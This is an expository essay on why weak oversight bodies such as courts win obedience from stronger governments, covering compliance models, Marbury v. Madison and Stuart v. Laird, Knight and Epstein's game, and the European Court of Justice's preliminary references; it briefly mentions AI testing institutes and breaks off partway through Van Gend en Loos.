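# How weak oversight institutions built authority over more powerful actors

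## Why a stronger actor obeys an overseer that cannot force it

Oversight institutions judge, inspect, test or set standards for the conduct of others. They include courts, prison inspectorates, accident investigators and standards organisations, and they often oversee governments or companies with far more money and force than they have. Some came to command obedience anyway, while others published findings that nobody acted on, or annoyed a government and lost their powers. Much of the theory about why they fared differently comes from the study of courts. It has more recently been applied to artificial intelligence, where the government institutes that test advanced models depend largely on the consent of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

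An overseer is a body whose job is to judge, inspect, test or set standards for others' conduct. The stronger actor is the government, firm or state being overseen, which could ignore or harm the overseer. Coercive power is the overseer's own ability to punish disobedience or physically stop the conduct. Compliance is doing what the overseer asks in a given case, for whatever reason. Authority is a settled expectation that people will follow the overseer's decisions, even unwelcome ones, and is more durable than compliance.

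### Hamilton's puzzle

The classic statement of the problem is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 78*, a May 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to enforce its judgments. He meant this partly as reassurance, since so weak a branch could never successfully attack the other two, but the same weakness left judges in continual danger from them.

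Hamilton's remedy was to let judges keep their posts during good behaviour, with no fixed term. That protects them from dismissal but does not explain why a president who hates a judgment would carry it out. Federalist No. 78 only hints at answers. The most interesting is that people who profit from an injustice today cannot be sure that the same spirit will not make them its victims tomorrow, so considerate people of every kind should prize firm courts. Political scientists still make a version of this appeal to self-interest.

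When one citizen sues another, the state can enforce the ruling by seizing the loser's property, but when the state itself loses, the party that has to obey also commands the police. For this reason, Staton and Moore (2011) argue in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* that national and international courts face the same problem enforcing rulings against a government, contrary to the common view that only international courts lack enforcement power. In one of their examples, after Germany's famously strong constitutional court ordered crucifixes out of classrooms, Bavarian state schools apparently put them up in rooms that had never had any.

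### Four options and a condition

A stronger actor that dislikes a decision can comply, evade quietly, defy openly or retaliate. An actor that obeys while it appeals is still complying. The United States openly defied the International Court of Justice when it ruled against the US mining of Nicaragua's harbours. Retaliation means acting against the overseer itself. Staton and Moore list the usual tools against courts: removing judges, refusing to reappoint them, and tampering with budgets or jurisdiction.

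Quiet evasion is much harder to see. After a federal judge in New Jersey demanded an accounting of the US government's conduct in immigration detention cases, a senior Justice Department official found 52 violations of court orders across 547 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. Officials had missed a bond hearing, moved detainees out of state and deported one person, all against orders. Many of the violations left no evidence on the case's docket, the legal publication Lawfare reported, and judges would probably not have known of them without the government's admission. Some may have been clerical failures, which look much the same as evasion from outside.

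A simple condition puts the actor's choice in one line. The actor complies when

c ≤ qL + V

Here c is what the actor gives up by doing what the overseer asks, q is the chance that somebody notices defiance, and L is the loss that voters, allies, customers or other courts then impose. V is the value to the actor of the overseer's continued service, which defiance would forfeit. The condition is useful for separating factors that the word "pressure" lumps together. It is a summary, not an established law of politics, and nobody has measured its terms for a real case.

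Suppose c is 10, q is 0.3, L is 20 and V is 3. Defiance then has an expected cost of 9, which is less than 10, so the actor defies. A change in any one term can reverse the result:

| Change | c | q | L | V | qL + V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 9 | Defies |
| Defiance is easier to notice | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 13 | Complies |
| The overseer asks for less | 8 | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 9 | Complies |
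| Others impose a heavier loss | 10 | 0.3 | 25 | 3 | 10.5 | Complies |
| The overseer is more useful | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 11 | Complies |

Among the methods in the historical record, conceding cases lowers c, publicity and negotiated access raise q, and making approval valuable raises V. Recruiting others to enforce raises L, and so does turning custom into law, because it adds legal penalties.

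Because q multiplies L, neither has much effect when the other is small. If the chance of notice in the example falls to 0.05, outsiders would have to threaten a loss of 140 to secure compliance. This also explains why an actor would rather evade a decision than defy it openly. Open defiance sets q at 1 and brings an expected loss of 23 in the starting case, compared with 9 for evasion. The condition leaves out what the actor would lose by retaliating against the overseer. Abolishing the overseer would also free the actor from every later demand, so a series of burdensome decisions could make abolition worthwhile even if no single decision would.

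V covers the reasons a government might want even a body that rules against it. Staton and Moore collect three from the research on why states create courts. An independent court makes a government's promises believable, for instance to investors who fear for their property. It protects today's majority after that majority loses office, which is close to Hamilton's point about tomorrow's victim. It also supplies information, such as news that a policy is failing or that another state is breaking a treaty. An actor that ignores this information loses its value whether or not anyone is watching. But investors stop believing a promise only after they learn it was broken, so strictly that part of V belongs under q with L.

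How large L must be depends on how much the overseer demands. For treaties, where the states themselves do the punishing, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use the criterion that punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. In their example, two states with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them, and each answers cheating by suspending its own cuts for a while. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's rewards, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut beyond about 37 percent. An overseer is not a party to a tariff treaty, but its backing can likewise be ample for small requests and fail completely for large ones.

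### The tolerance interval

The condition treats the overseer's demand as given, but in practice an overseer chooses what to ask for, and a careful one considers how the actor is likely to respond. *The Role of Constitutional Courts* (Epstein, Knight and Shvetsova 2001) models that choice for a court facing a president and two chambers of parliament. Each has an ideal point, the position on a policy line that it most prefers, and prefers outcomes closer to that point. Politicians can attack the court by overriding, evading or disregarding a decision, or by harming the court in some other way, but attacking leaves them worse off in some way. Each politician therefore has a tolerance interval around its ideal point, the range of decisions that it dislikes but would rather accept than fight. The court is safe from attack when its decision falls within every politician's interval.

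Suppose policy can fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and parliament (treated as a single chamber for simplicity) prefers 3, the president 8 and the court 4. Suppose also that attacking the court would move policy to the attacker's preferred point, but would hurt the attacker as much as a policy 3 points away from it. Parliament will then tolerate any policy from 0 to 6, and the president any policy from 5 to 10.

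```
                    0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
Parliament          |-----------*-----------|
President                               |-----------*-------|
Court                               *
Safe decisions                          |===|

* = ideal point
```

The court would like to rule at 4, but that would provoke the president, so its best safe ruling is 5. Moving from 4 to 5 is a strategic concession, in which the court gives way on a present case to protect its position in later ones. Many scholars think the US Supreme Court did this in Marbury v. Madison (1803). If the loss an attacker would suffer from attacking the court rises to 4, the president tolerates anything from 4 upward and the court can rule as it wishes. If that loss falls to 2, parliament tolerates nothing above 5 and the president nothing below 6. No ruling is then safe, and the model predicts that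 a prudent court will decline the case.

According to Epstein and colleagues, four things widen an interval: the case's low importance to the politician, clear and consensual past decisions by the court in the area, a ruling close to what the public wants, and public confidence in the court. They call this confidence diffuse support, meaning public backing for an institution that survives dislike of particular decisions. In the model, a court's authority grows through diffuse support. A court that keeps ruling inside the overlap of the intervals builds a record of obeyed decisions. Public confidence then rises, politicians lose more by attacking the court, and the intervals widen. Repeated rulings outside the overlap invite attacks, which reduce confidence and narrow the intervals.

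James Gibson and other researchers had argued that diffuse support does not respond to particular rulings. Epstein and colleagues reply that support grows from a long run of decisions that the other branches accept, whatever the public thinks of each one. That is plausible, but their own application to Russia does little to confirm it. Trust in the Constitutional Court there stood at 10 percent in January 1993 and changed little later in the decade, and the intervals that did lengthen, over federalism, lengthened mainly because politicians had stopped fighting about it. The idea that a court's range is limited, and that the limits move, seems to deserve more confidence than the claim that the court's good behaviour moves them.

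In the model, the distance between a ruling and the politician's ideal point corresponds to c in the condition, and what the politician loses by attacking corresponds to qL + V. But the basic model assumes that every player knows every other player's position and tolerance, and its outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone notices a violation. It therefore explains open confrontation better than the quiet evasion in the New Jersey cases. Georg Vanberg's work on Germany fills part of this gap by making public pressure depend on how visible a conflict is.

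### Why compliance does not prove authority

When an actor complies, the overseer may have gained very little, because the actor might have done the same thing anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in her own district than in a well-funded one, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little. A better measure is what Downs and colleagues call depth, the difference between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it. Depth is much harder to observe than a compliance rate, because what the state would have done can only be estimated.

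The overseer may also have chosen a decision that was easier to obey. In the example above, the court secures full compliance both when it rules at 5 and attacks cost 3, and when it rules at 4 and attacks cost 4. A tally of obeyed decisions would be the same in both cases, but the politicians accept the judges' own view only in the second. Because a court that is always obeyed may just be ruling as the government wants, Staton and Moore define judicial power as both autonomy in deciding and effectiveness in securing obedience. They call it fallacious to infer power from compliance alone.

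Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016), in *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, offer a practical test of whether a court with formal powers has authority in fact. People must recognise an obligation to comply and take meaningful action towards giving the ruling full effect. A public statement without action fails the test, as does conduct that only happens to match the ruling. A court can still pass, however, if it softened its decision in advance to secure compliance. Alter and colleagues also classify authority by who responds in this way. It is narrow if only the parties to a case do, intermediate if governments and future litigants in similar positions do too, and extensive if lawyers, campaigners, industries and scholars also treat the rulings as binding.

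By this measure, neither a single refusal nor a single success proves much. The United Kingdom refused to comply with a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on prisoners' voting, but Ireland, which was not a party, changed its law in response. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican nationals on death row. The government withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over future disputes of that kind, but President George W. Bush also directed state courts to give the judgment effect. The US Supreme Court later held his directive unconstitutional. Alter and colleagues count the directive as recognition of the court's authority. That reading is generous, since most of the prisoners gained nothing from the directive, but it distinguishes a government that accepts an obligation and fails to meet it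 from one that denies having any.

Even old, well-established courts can lose authority. In *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, an Associated Press review of court records, Thanawala (2026) reports that legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations of court rulings over the full terms of other recent US administrations. In the first 15 months of the second Trump administration, district judges found that it had violated an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31. In 15 of them, higher courts allowed the underlying policy, limited the lower court's response, or both, and the White House maintains that it complies with lawful rulings. There are far more cases brought by individual immigration detainees.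 *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio 2026) counts that many in which judges had documented the government ignoring their orders. Some of the lapses were trivial, but Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* includes a case only if a judge found that the government had not fully followed a specific order.

The review found no such ruling in seven out of eight of the policy lawsuits, which might count as a good record of compliance, but the expectation that orders will be obeyed has weakened. Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told Thanawala that judges now issue orders, see them go unfulfilled, and then have to ask why.

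## How the US Supreme Court gave up cases and kept the power of review, 1801–1805

In 1801 the US Supreme Court had little authority. John Marshall became chief justice only after John Jay turned the job down, and the Court had no rooms of its own and sat in the basement of the Capitol, according to Houck's *Judicial Review, the Long-Run Game* (2014). Over the next four years, a hostile president and Congress abolished a layer of federal courts, kept the Supreme Court from sitting for 14 months and impeached two judges, one of them a Supreme Court justice. Yet they removed no justices, and the Court kept judicial review, the power to refuse to apply a law because it conflicts with the constitution.

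In the popular account, Marshall kept the power of judicial review by giving up the cases before him. *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (Knight and Epstein, 1996) models the episode as a game, which makes it possible to work out when such a strategic concession would succeed. Some historical evidence challenges the popular account by suggesting that Jefferson never wanted to take that power away.

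### The fight over the courts

President John Adams's Federalist party lost the presidency and Congress in the election of 1800. Thomas Jefferson's Democratic-Republicans did not take office until March 1801, and the Federalists used the months in between to fill the courts. Adams nominated Marshall, his Secretary of State, as chief justice. The Judiciary Act of February 1801 created new circuit courts and let Adams choose their life-tenured judges. It relieved the Supreme Court justices of "riding circuit", the long journeys to hear cases around the country, which they loathed. It also shrank the Supreme Court, so that two justices would have to leave before Jefferson could appoint one. Houck notes that the lower courts did need expanding, but that some of these provisions served only the Federalists.

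In his last days in office, Adams also appointed justices of the peace for the District of Columbia, among the so-called midnight appointments. Marshall, who was still Secretary of State, failed to deliver some of their commissions, the signed and sealed documents of appointment. Jefferson found them on a table at the State Department and forbade anyone to send them out. In December 1801, William Marbury and three other disappointed appointees asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding an official to perform a duty, against the new Secretary of State, James Madison. Madison did not appear. The Court ordered him to show why it should not issue the writ.

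The next month Jefferson asked Congress to repeal the 1801 Act. Historians disagree about whether the Court's order to Madison provoked him or he had planned the repeal all along. Congress passed the Repeal Act in March 1802, which abolished the new circuit courts and their judgeships and required the justices to travel to hear circuit cases again. In April it passed the Amendatory Act, which cancelled the Supreme Court's next two sittings so that the Court could not rule on the repeal before February 1803. James Monroe warned Jefferson that this would make the Republicans look as if they doubted their own case. Federalists asked why a Congress that could suspend the Court for fourteen months could not suspend it for twenty years.

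The justices made their first concession by letter. Marshall doubted that they could lawfully sit as circuit judges without separate commissions, and he asked his colleagues whether they should refuse. All but Samuel Chase thought refusal too dangerous, and in the autumn they rode circuit. Federalist lawyers challenged the Repeal Act in several of their courts. *Stuart v. Laird*, a casebook note from Oxford University Press, reports that the lawyers typically withdrew these challenges after a private talk with the justice. In Virginia, Marshall rejected one without writing an opinion, and the losing side appealed to the full Court.

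By February 1803 the Court therefore had to decide two political cases, Marbury's and the appeal over the Repeal Act. Days before the justices heard Marbury's case, Jefferson sent Congress evidence against John Pickering, a Federalist district judge in New Hampshire.

### What the Court gave up and what it claimed

The Court decided Marbury v. Madison on 24 February 1803, by four votes to none. Marshall wrote the opinion, although the case arose from his own failure to deliver the commissions. He first concluded that Marbury had a right to his commission, because the appointment was complete once the president had signed the document and the Secretary of State had sealed it. He then concluded that Marbury was entitled to a remedy. Courts could not question matters that the constitution left to the president's discretion, but delivering this commission was a legal duty.

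Finally, Marshall asked whether the Supreme Court could provide the remedy. Marbury had started his case there, relying on section 13 of the Judiciary Act of 1789, which allowed the Court to issue writs of mandamus to federal officials. But the Constitution lets the Court act as a trial court only in cases involving foreign diplomats or a state, and otherwise only hear appeals. Marshall reasoned that if section 13 let Marbury start in the Supreme Court, it conflicted with the Constitution, which judges had to follow instead. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction, and Marbury never served.

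The Court left Marbury without his job and gave up a small piece of its own jurisdiction. In return, it claimed the power to disregard an act of Congress and also the power to decide whether a cabinet member had broken the law. Only the claim about Congress affected the outcome. Critics have long complained that Marshall should have taken up jurisdiction first, which would have left him no room to lecture Jefferson. They also say he could easily have read section 13 as merely naming a remedy, which would have left no conflict with the Constitution. Weinberg (2003), in *Our Marbury*, rejects these complaints as overdone.

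Six days later, on 2 March, the Court upheld the Repeal Act in Stuart v. Laird. Charles Lee, the former attorney general who had also represented Marbury, argued that Congress had unlawfully displaced judges who had done nothing wrong. Marshall did not take part because he had tried the case on circuit, and Justice William Paterson wrote a short opinion that barely addressed Lee's argument. Paterson held that Congress could move cases from one lower court to another, and that justices could sit on circuit without separate commissions because they had done so for years without objection. The Court conceded much more here than it had by denying Marbury his job. It kept only the premise that it could review the Repeal Act, while letting Congress abolish the new courts, leaving open whether Congress could remove life-tenured judges this way, and accepting circuit duty that would last for decades.

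Houck argues that the two decisions worked as a pair and depended on Marshall's scolding of the administration. The scolding showed the justices' political sympathies, so when they still ruled for Jefferson's side, they appeared to be following the law rather than their party. The reading is neat, but the justices might have written the same two opinions out of fear.

The attack on the judges continued. On the day the Court decided Stuart, the House of Representatives impeached Pickering, whose drinking and mental illness worried even Federalists, and a year later the Senate removed him. The House impeached Justice Chase in March 1804. He had campaigned openly for Adams, presided over trials for sedition (publishing false attacks on the government) with an obvious bias towards conviction, and denounced the Repeal Act to a grand jury in May 1803.

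Marshall was so alarmed that he wrote to Chase suggesting that Congress hear appeals from the Court's legal opinions, as a milder alternative to removing the judges who gave them. Such appeals might have undone everything he had claimed in Marbury. Marshall was apparently ready to give up judicial review to protect the judges, which makes it hard to believe that he had a master plan to save it.

In the end he did not have to, because the Senate acquitted Chase on 1 March 1805. One explanation, which Knight and Epstein take from the historian Robert McCloskey, is that the Court had done so little to provoke senators that many were not angry enough to destroy its independence. But the prosecution was also badly prepared, Jefferson's party was dividing into radicals and moderates, and its victory in the 1804 elections had made the judges look less threatening. With so many possible causes, nobody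 can say how much the Court's restraint contributed to the acquittal.

### Knight and Epstein's game

Knight and Epstein, who also helped develop the tolerance-interval model, treat the events as a single game between Jefferson and Marshall. Jefferson first decides whether to seek repeal. Marshall then rules on the repeal at circuit, on Marbury's job and section 13, and on the repeal again in the full Court. Finally, Jefferson either accepts the result or tries to have Marshall impeached and removed. If the Court orders Madison to deliver the commission, Jefferson can also ignore the order. Neither man knows whether Congress would go along with an impeachment, but both believe it would succeed with probability p.

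Each player ranks three goals and gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1. Knight and Epstein judge from letters and biographies that Marshall cared most about judicial review, then about the structure of the courts, and least about party advantage. For Jefferson the order was structure, party, then review. Historians disagree about whether Jefferson wanted judicial review or opposed it, so there are two versions of the game. He opposes it in version A and favours it in version B. The scores are:

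```
Jefferson, A = 3 × repeal + 2 × posts - review + impeachment
Jefferson, B = 3 × repeal + 2 × posts + review + impeachment
Marshall     = 3 × review - 2 × repeal - posts - impeachment
```

Each of four outcomes counts +1 if it happens, −1 if the opposite happens, and 0 if nothing changes. The outcomes are that the Repeal Act stands, Jefferson's party fills the disputed posts, the Court establishes review, and an impeachment succeeds. A successful impeachment also reverses anything the Court had won, so the Repeal Act stands and review fails.

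We can solve the game by working backwards from Jefferson's last move. We assume that an impeachment succeeds with probability p = 0.8, and that Marshall has denied Marbury the job and struck down section 13, so only the Repeal Act remains. If Marshall upholds it in version B, Jefferson gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 by accepting. A successful impeachment would give him 3 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 5, because he would gain Marshall's removal but lose judicial review, which he likes. A failed one would give him 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5. Both are less than 6, so he accepts. If Marshall strikes down the Repeal Act instead, Jefferson gets 0 by accepting and an average of 3.8 by impeaching (5 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2), so he impeaches.

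| Version | Ruling on the Repeal Act | Jefferson accepts | Impeachment succeeds | Impeachment fails | Average from impeaching, p = 0.8 | Jefferson's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upheld | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | Impeach |
| A | Struck down | −2 | 7 | −3 | 5 | Impeach |
| B | Upheld | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Accept |
| B | Struck down | 0 | 5 | −1 | 3.8 | Impeach |

In version B, Marshall can foresee all this. Upholding the Repeal Act gives him a payoff of 0, while striking it down gives him −7 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2, an average of −4.6. He upholds it, as the real Court did. Knight and Epstein conclude that Stuart, not Marbury, saved him from impeachment. They add that he might have struck the Act down if Jefferson's position had seemed only slightly weaker. But with their numbers, the probability of the −7 outcome would have to fall from 0.8 to below 5/12, or about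 0.42, for Marshall to prefer striking it down.

The same concession fails in version A, where impeachment could end judicial review as well as remove Marshall, so Jefferson prefers it whenever p is above 0.25. Marshall's best course would be to leave section 13 alone and give up review too, but Jefferson would still impeach him, because with p at 0.8 removing Marshall is reason enough to try. Conceding cases does not protect an overseer from an actor who objects to its power itself and expects an attack to succeed. Upholding the Repeal Act gave Jefferson a ruling within the tolerance interval, but that helped only because he could also tolerate the Court having the power to rule.

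Version B reproduces what happened and version A does not, so Knight and Epstein infer that Jefferson favoured judicial review and that Marshall knew it. That inference depends heavily on the weights they assumed. If Jefferson's weight on review is 0, meaning he neither likes nor dislikes it, accepting after Stuart gives him 5 and impeaching averages 5.6. On these numbers, he would have impeached Marshall unless he favoured review at least a little. If he does favour review but the value he puts on removing Marshall rises from 1 to 3, accepting gives him 6 and impeaching averages 6.2. A 3 doesn't seem absurd, given how much the two men despised each other.

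The payoffs also imply that public defiance does the Court no harm, a strange assumption about an institution with so little prestige. In version B, if the Court upholds the Repeal Act but orders Madison to deliver the commission, Jefferson's best reply is to ignore the order. He then gets 6 and Marshall gets 0, the same as when Marshall denies Marbury the job, because Knight and Epstein count review as established in both cases. The game can therefore explain why Marshall gave way in Stuart, but not why he gave way in Marbury.

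The assumption that p was high has better support. Jefferson's party controlled both elected branches, Pennsylvania's legislature had voted on party lines in 1803 to impeach a Federalist state judge, and Marshall sounds worried in his letter to Chase. Chase's acquittal suggests that the real odds may have been lower, but the game depends on what the players believed beforehand.

### Whether Marbury established anything

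If Jefferson did favour judicial review, the Court's achievement was smaller and easier to explain, because the Court kept a power that its strongest opponent did not want to destroy. Knight and Epstein similarly attribute the Court's authority for judicial review to its being "politically viable at the time", and expressly not to a brilliant move by Marshall against overwhelming opposition.

Evidence outside the game also supports the view that Jefferson favored judicial review. Law & Liberty's *What Did John Marshall Accomplish in Marbury v. Madison?* recounts that in 1789 he recommended a bill of rights to Madison partly because it would give judges a legal check on government. In the 1790s his followers complained that the courts refused to strike down Federalist laws. A US attorney in his administration told the Supreme Court in 1805 that every court in the country had to decide constitutional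 questions when they arose. But some Republicans who had earlier supported judicial review denied in the 1802 repeal debates that the Court had any such power, and one of Jefferson's biographers thought he equated absolute judicial supremacy with tyranny. These positions are compatible, because a president can accept that judges may disregard an unconstitutional law and still reject the idea that everyone else must adopt their reading of the Constitution.

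Judicial review predated Marbury v. Madison (1803). Federalists and their opponents had both taken it for granted in the debates over ratifying the Constitution, according to The American Interest's 2020 review of Keith Whittington's book *Repugnant Laws*. Whittington (2009) reports in *Judicial Review of Congress Before the Civil War* that judges had found statutes unconstitutional in more than thirty state and federal cases before Marbury. Marbury was the sixth case in which the Supreme Court reviewed a federal statute and the third in which it refused to apply one. In 1794 it had invalidated a scheme that made judges assess injured veterans' pension claims. In 1800, in Mossman v. Higginson, it had declined to hear a lawsuit between foreigners, although the Judiciary Act seemed to allow it. The pension ruling went unreported and neither case caused much controversy, which helps explain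 why textbooks leave them out.

The story of Marshall's brilliant escape came much later. In that story, Madison would have ignored an order to deliver the commission, making the Court look ridiculous, but declining to give the order would have made the Court look cowed, so Marshall found a way to avoid both outcomes. Weinberg traces the story to the early twentieth century, chiefly to the legal scholar Edward Corwin and to Albert Beveridge's biography of Marshall. Biographies of Marshall from 1885 and 1905 do not contain it. The Court also did not often cite Marbury as authority for judicial review before the twentieth century. According to Whittington, lawyers and scholars then deliberately promoted the case to defend judicial review when courts were using it against economic regulation.

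Houck makes the best case that Marbury still changed something. He argues that most early Americans accepted only a weak form of review, in which judges refused to apply laws that plainly broke the Constitution, such as one allowing a president under the age of 35. Marshall claimed more, because the clause he relied on was open to more than one reading, and he imposed his own. Whittington lends this some indirect support, observing that the conflict between statute and Constitution was less clear in Marbury than in Mossman. But Marshall did not write that the Court was the only or final interpreter of the Constitution. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* points out that this idea is a later misreading. Marshall was largely repeating Hamilton's argument in Federalist 78.

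Marshall's claim to supervise the executive angered Jefferson. Nearly twenty years later, Jefferson was still complaining that Marshall had announced what the Court would have ordered if it had had jurisdiction, and that lawyers kept citing this aside as settled law. On this point, Marshall had kept the claim and given up only the order, which left Jefferson with nothing to disobey.

Weinberg disputes the further revisionist claim that Marshall was a coward and Marbury an inglorious retreat. She questions whether Jefferson would have defied an order. If he would have obeyed, Marshall made a real concession by not issuing one. Whittington thinks Jefferson would probably have ignored it, in which case Marshall gave up very little. Nobody can settle this, because Marshall never issued the order. Stuart is firmer evidence of a concession, because the Court plainly chose not to challenge a law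 that mattered to the governing party, even though Marshall himself had doubts about it. Whittington calls Stuart the important episode of judicial review to come out of the change of government. Levinson (2020), in *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court*, regrets that law schools rarely teach it alongside Marbury.

### How the Court used the power

Graber (1998), in *Establishing Judicial Review?*, argues that for years the Court kept its power of review by never using it against anyone strong. A power kept this way may not be worth much. In his account, Marshall's first strategic retreat came in 1801, in United States v. Schooner Peggy, a case about a French ship that an American vessel had captured. The Court awarded the proceeds of the ship's sale to its French owners, as Jefferson's administration wanted. It also declared that it would not follow any treaty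 that deprived Americans of their constitutional rights, but this claim of power did not affect the outcome. The Court followed the same pattern in Marbury two years later. According to Graber, the early Marshall Court always reached the result the administration favoured, much as the previous justices had favoured the Federalists while they governed.

Graber's finding makes it hard to call these years a triumph of judicial independence, since the administration was obeying only rulings it welcomed. Graber places the real test later, when the justices began ordering elected officials to act against their wishes.

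Whittington found that the Court limited Congress more often before the Civil War than the textbook version suggests. In that version, after Marbury the Court struck down no other federal law until Dred Scott v. Sandford in 1857, when it denied Congress the power to ban slavery in the western territories. Whittington ran keyword searches on every Supreme Court opinion, read the roughly 9,000 cases they returned, and found 62 between 1789 and 1861 in which the Court substantively reviewed a federal law. In 32 percent of those 62 cases, the Court struck the law down or limited it on constitutional grounds, a higher rate than the 25 percent he found for the Court's whole history.

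These figures depend on what counts as striking a law down. Whittington includes cases in which the Court refused to apply a law to the facts before it but left the text standing, while the official list of unconstitutional statutes omits them. Including them seems right for judging whether the Court was using its power, but less so for judging whether it was confronting anyone. Most of the limits the Court placed on laws concerned technical matters such as the courts' own jurisdiction, and it nearly always upheld politically important federal laws. Dred Scott did void a major law, but the dominant party wanted that outcome.

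Whittington's later book, *Repugnant Laws* (2019), extends the count to 2018. Its appendix, *Identifying Cases of Judicial Review* (2019), counts 1,308 cases, of which 345 limited or invalidated a federal law and 963 upheld one. In *A New Database of Cases Reviewing the Constitutionality of Federal Laws* (2019), Whittington describes the Court as a kind of partner of the dominant political coalition, more active than people assume but perhaps less consequential. For the early period, this suggests that the Court made judicial review normal by using it often when little was at stake. Litigants and lawyers got used to bringing constitutional objections to judges, and Congress had little reason to mind.

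The Court was bolder towards the states, where it could expect the national government's support. In 1809, in United States v. Peters, it ordered Pennsylvania to obey a federal judgment over money from a captured ship. The governor called out the militia to prevent enforcement and asked President James Madison, who had been the defendant in Marbury, to intervene. Madison replied that the law required him to carry out such judgments. Pennsylvania gave in, and a court later convicted the militia's commander. In 1810 the Court struck down a state law as unconstitutional for the first time.

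Marshall used much the same method in Cohens v. Virginia (1821) as he had in Marbury. Virginia had fined two brothers for selling tickets in a lottery that Congress had authorised for the District of Columbia, and it denied that the Supreme Court could hear an appeal from a state criminal court. Marshall held that it could, because the case raised a question of federal law. He then decided that Congress had not meant the lottery to extend into Virginia, and upheld the fine. Virginia won and had no order to disobey, while the Court established that it could review state criminal judgments on federal questions. Congress had given the Court this jurisdiction in the Judiciary Act of 1789, the same act whose section 13 Marshall had struck down in Marbury, so the Court was using a power that Congress wanted it to have.

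Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In Worcester v. Georgia (1832), the Court held that his conviction was void because federal treaties and statutes governed relations with the Cherokee, and Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia could comply only by releasing him, and it refused. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee moved west, did nothing to make the state comply. Marshall was still chief justice, and the Court's claim to review state action was far better established than when Pennsylvania backed down, but this time the president sided with the state. Worcester stayed in prison until Georgia's governor released him in January 1833, and in 1838 the army drove most of the remaining Cherokee from their land.

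## How the European Court of Justice got national courts to enforce its rulings

Unlike the US Supreme Court, which prevailed over Pennsylvania with a president's backing but failed against Georgia without it, the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg had no president to turn to. In 1958 it began interpreting the treaty of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Community then had six member states and no police or army. Its executive, the European Commission, could sue a government for breaking the treaty, but if the Commission won, the Court could only declare the breach. Since 1993 the Commission has been able to ask for fines, but as Carrubba and Gabel (2013) note in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, the Court still cannot make a government pay.

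The Court came to rely on national judges, who could order their own governments to obey European law. It reached them through a procedure that the treaty's drafters had intended to keep interpretation of that law uniform.

### The preliminary reference

In a preliminary reference, a national court asks the Court of Justice what European law means or whether a European measure is valid. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, an official summary, calls the reply a preliminary ruling. A typical case runs as follows:

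1. A person or company in a domestic lawsuit argues that a national rule conflicts with European law.
2. The judge pauses the case and sends a question to Luxembourg. Most judges may choose whether to ask, but a court whose decision nobody can appeal must generally do so.
3. The parties, the Commission and any interested governments give the Court their opinions.
4. The Court says what European law means. It does not decide the lawsuit or strike down the national rule.
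5. The national judge applies the answer and gives judgment.

The procedure ends in an ordinary Dutch or Italian judgment, so a government that ignores it is disobeying its own courts. Joseph Weiler, in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), thought this mattered greatly, because a government that claims to respect the rule of law can ignore an international tribunal more easily than its own judges. In the condition c ≤ qL + V, the procedure raises L, the loss that others impose for defiance, because defiance now breaks domestic law as well. It also raises q, the chance that somebody notices, because the winning litigant has good reason to complain. The European Court's answer also applies well beyond the one lawsuit, because judges in every member state have to follow it.

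This could work against governments only if private people could rely on the treaty in national courts and the treaty prevailed over conflicting national laws. The treaty's text did not clearly provide for either.

### Van Gend en Loos and Costa v ENEL

In September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical, ureaformaldehyde, from West Germany. Customs charged an 8 percent duty. The firm said the rate had been 3 percent when the treaty took effect, and Article 12 forbade member states to raise duties on trade with each other. The Dutch authorities replied that the product had previously been taxed at 10 percent under a different heading, so the duty had fallen. The Tariefcommissie, the Dutch tribunal of last resort for customs disputes, asked the European Court of Justice whether a private firm could rely on Article 12.

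Three of the six governments filed opinions against the firm, which was disputing a few percentage points of duty on a chemical. Their argument was respectable, because the treaty already let the Commission or another state sue a state that broke it. In its *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos* (1963), the European Court of Justice nevertheless held that the treaty had created a new legal order whose subjects included individuals as well as states. Article 12 was a clear and unconditional prohibition, so individuals, including every importer in the Community, could enforce it before national judges, a principle called direct effect. The Court added that moving a product to a more highly taxed heading counted as an illegal increase. The firm had won on the law, but the Court left the Dutch tribunal to work out which heading had applied before.

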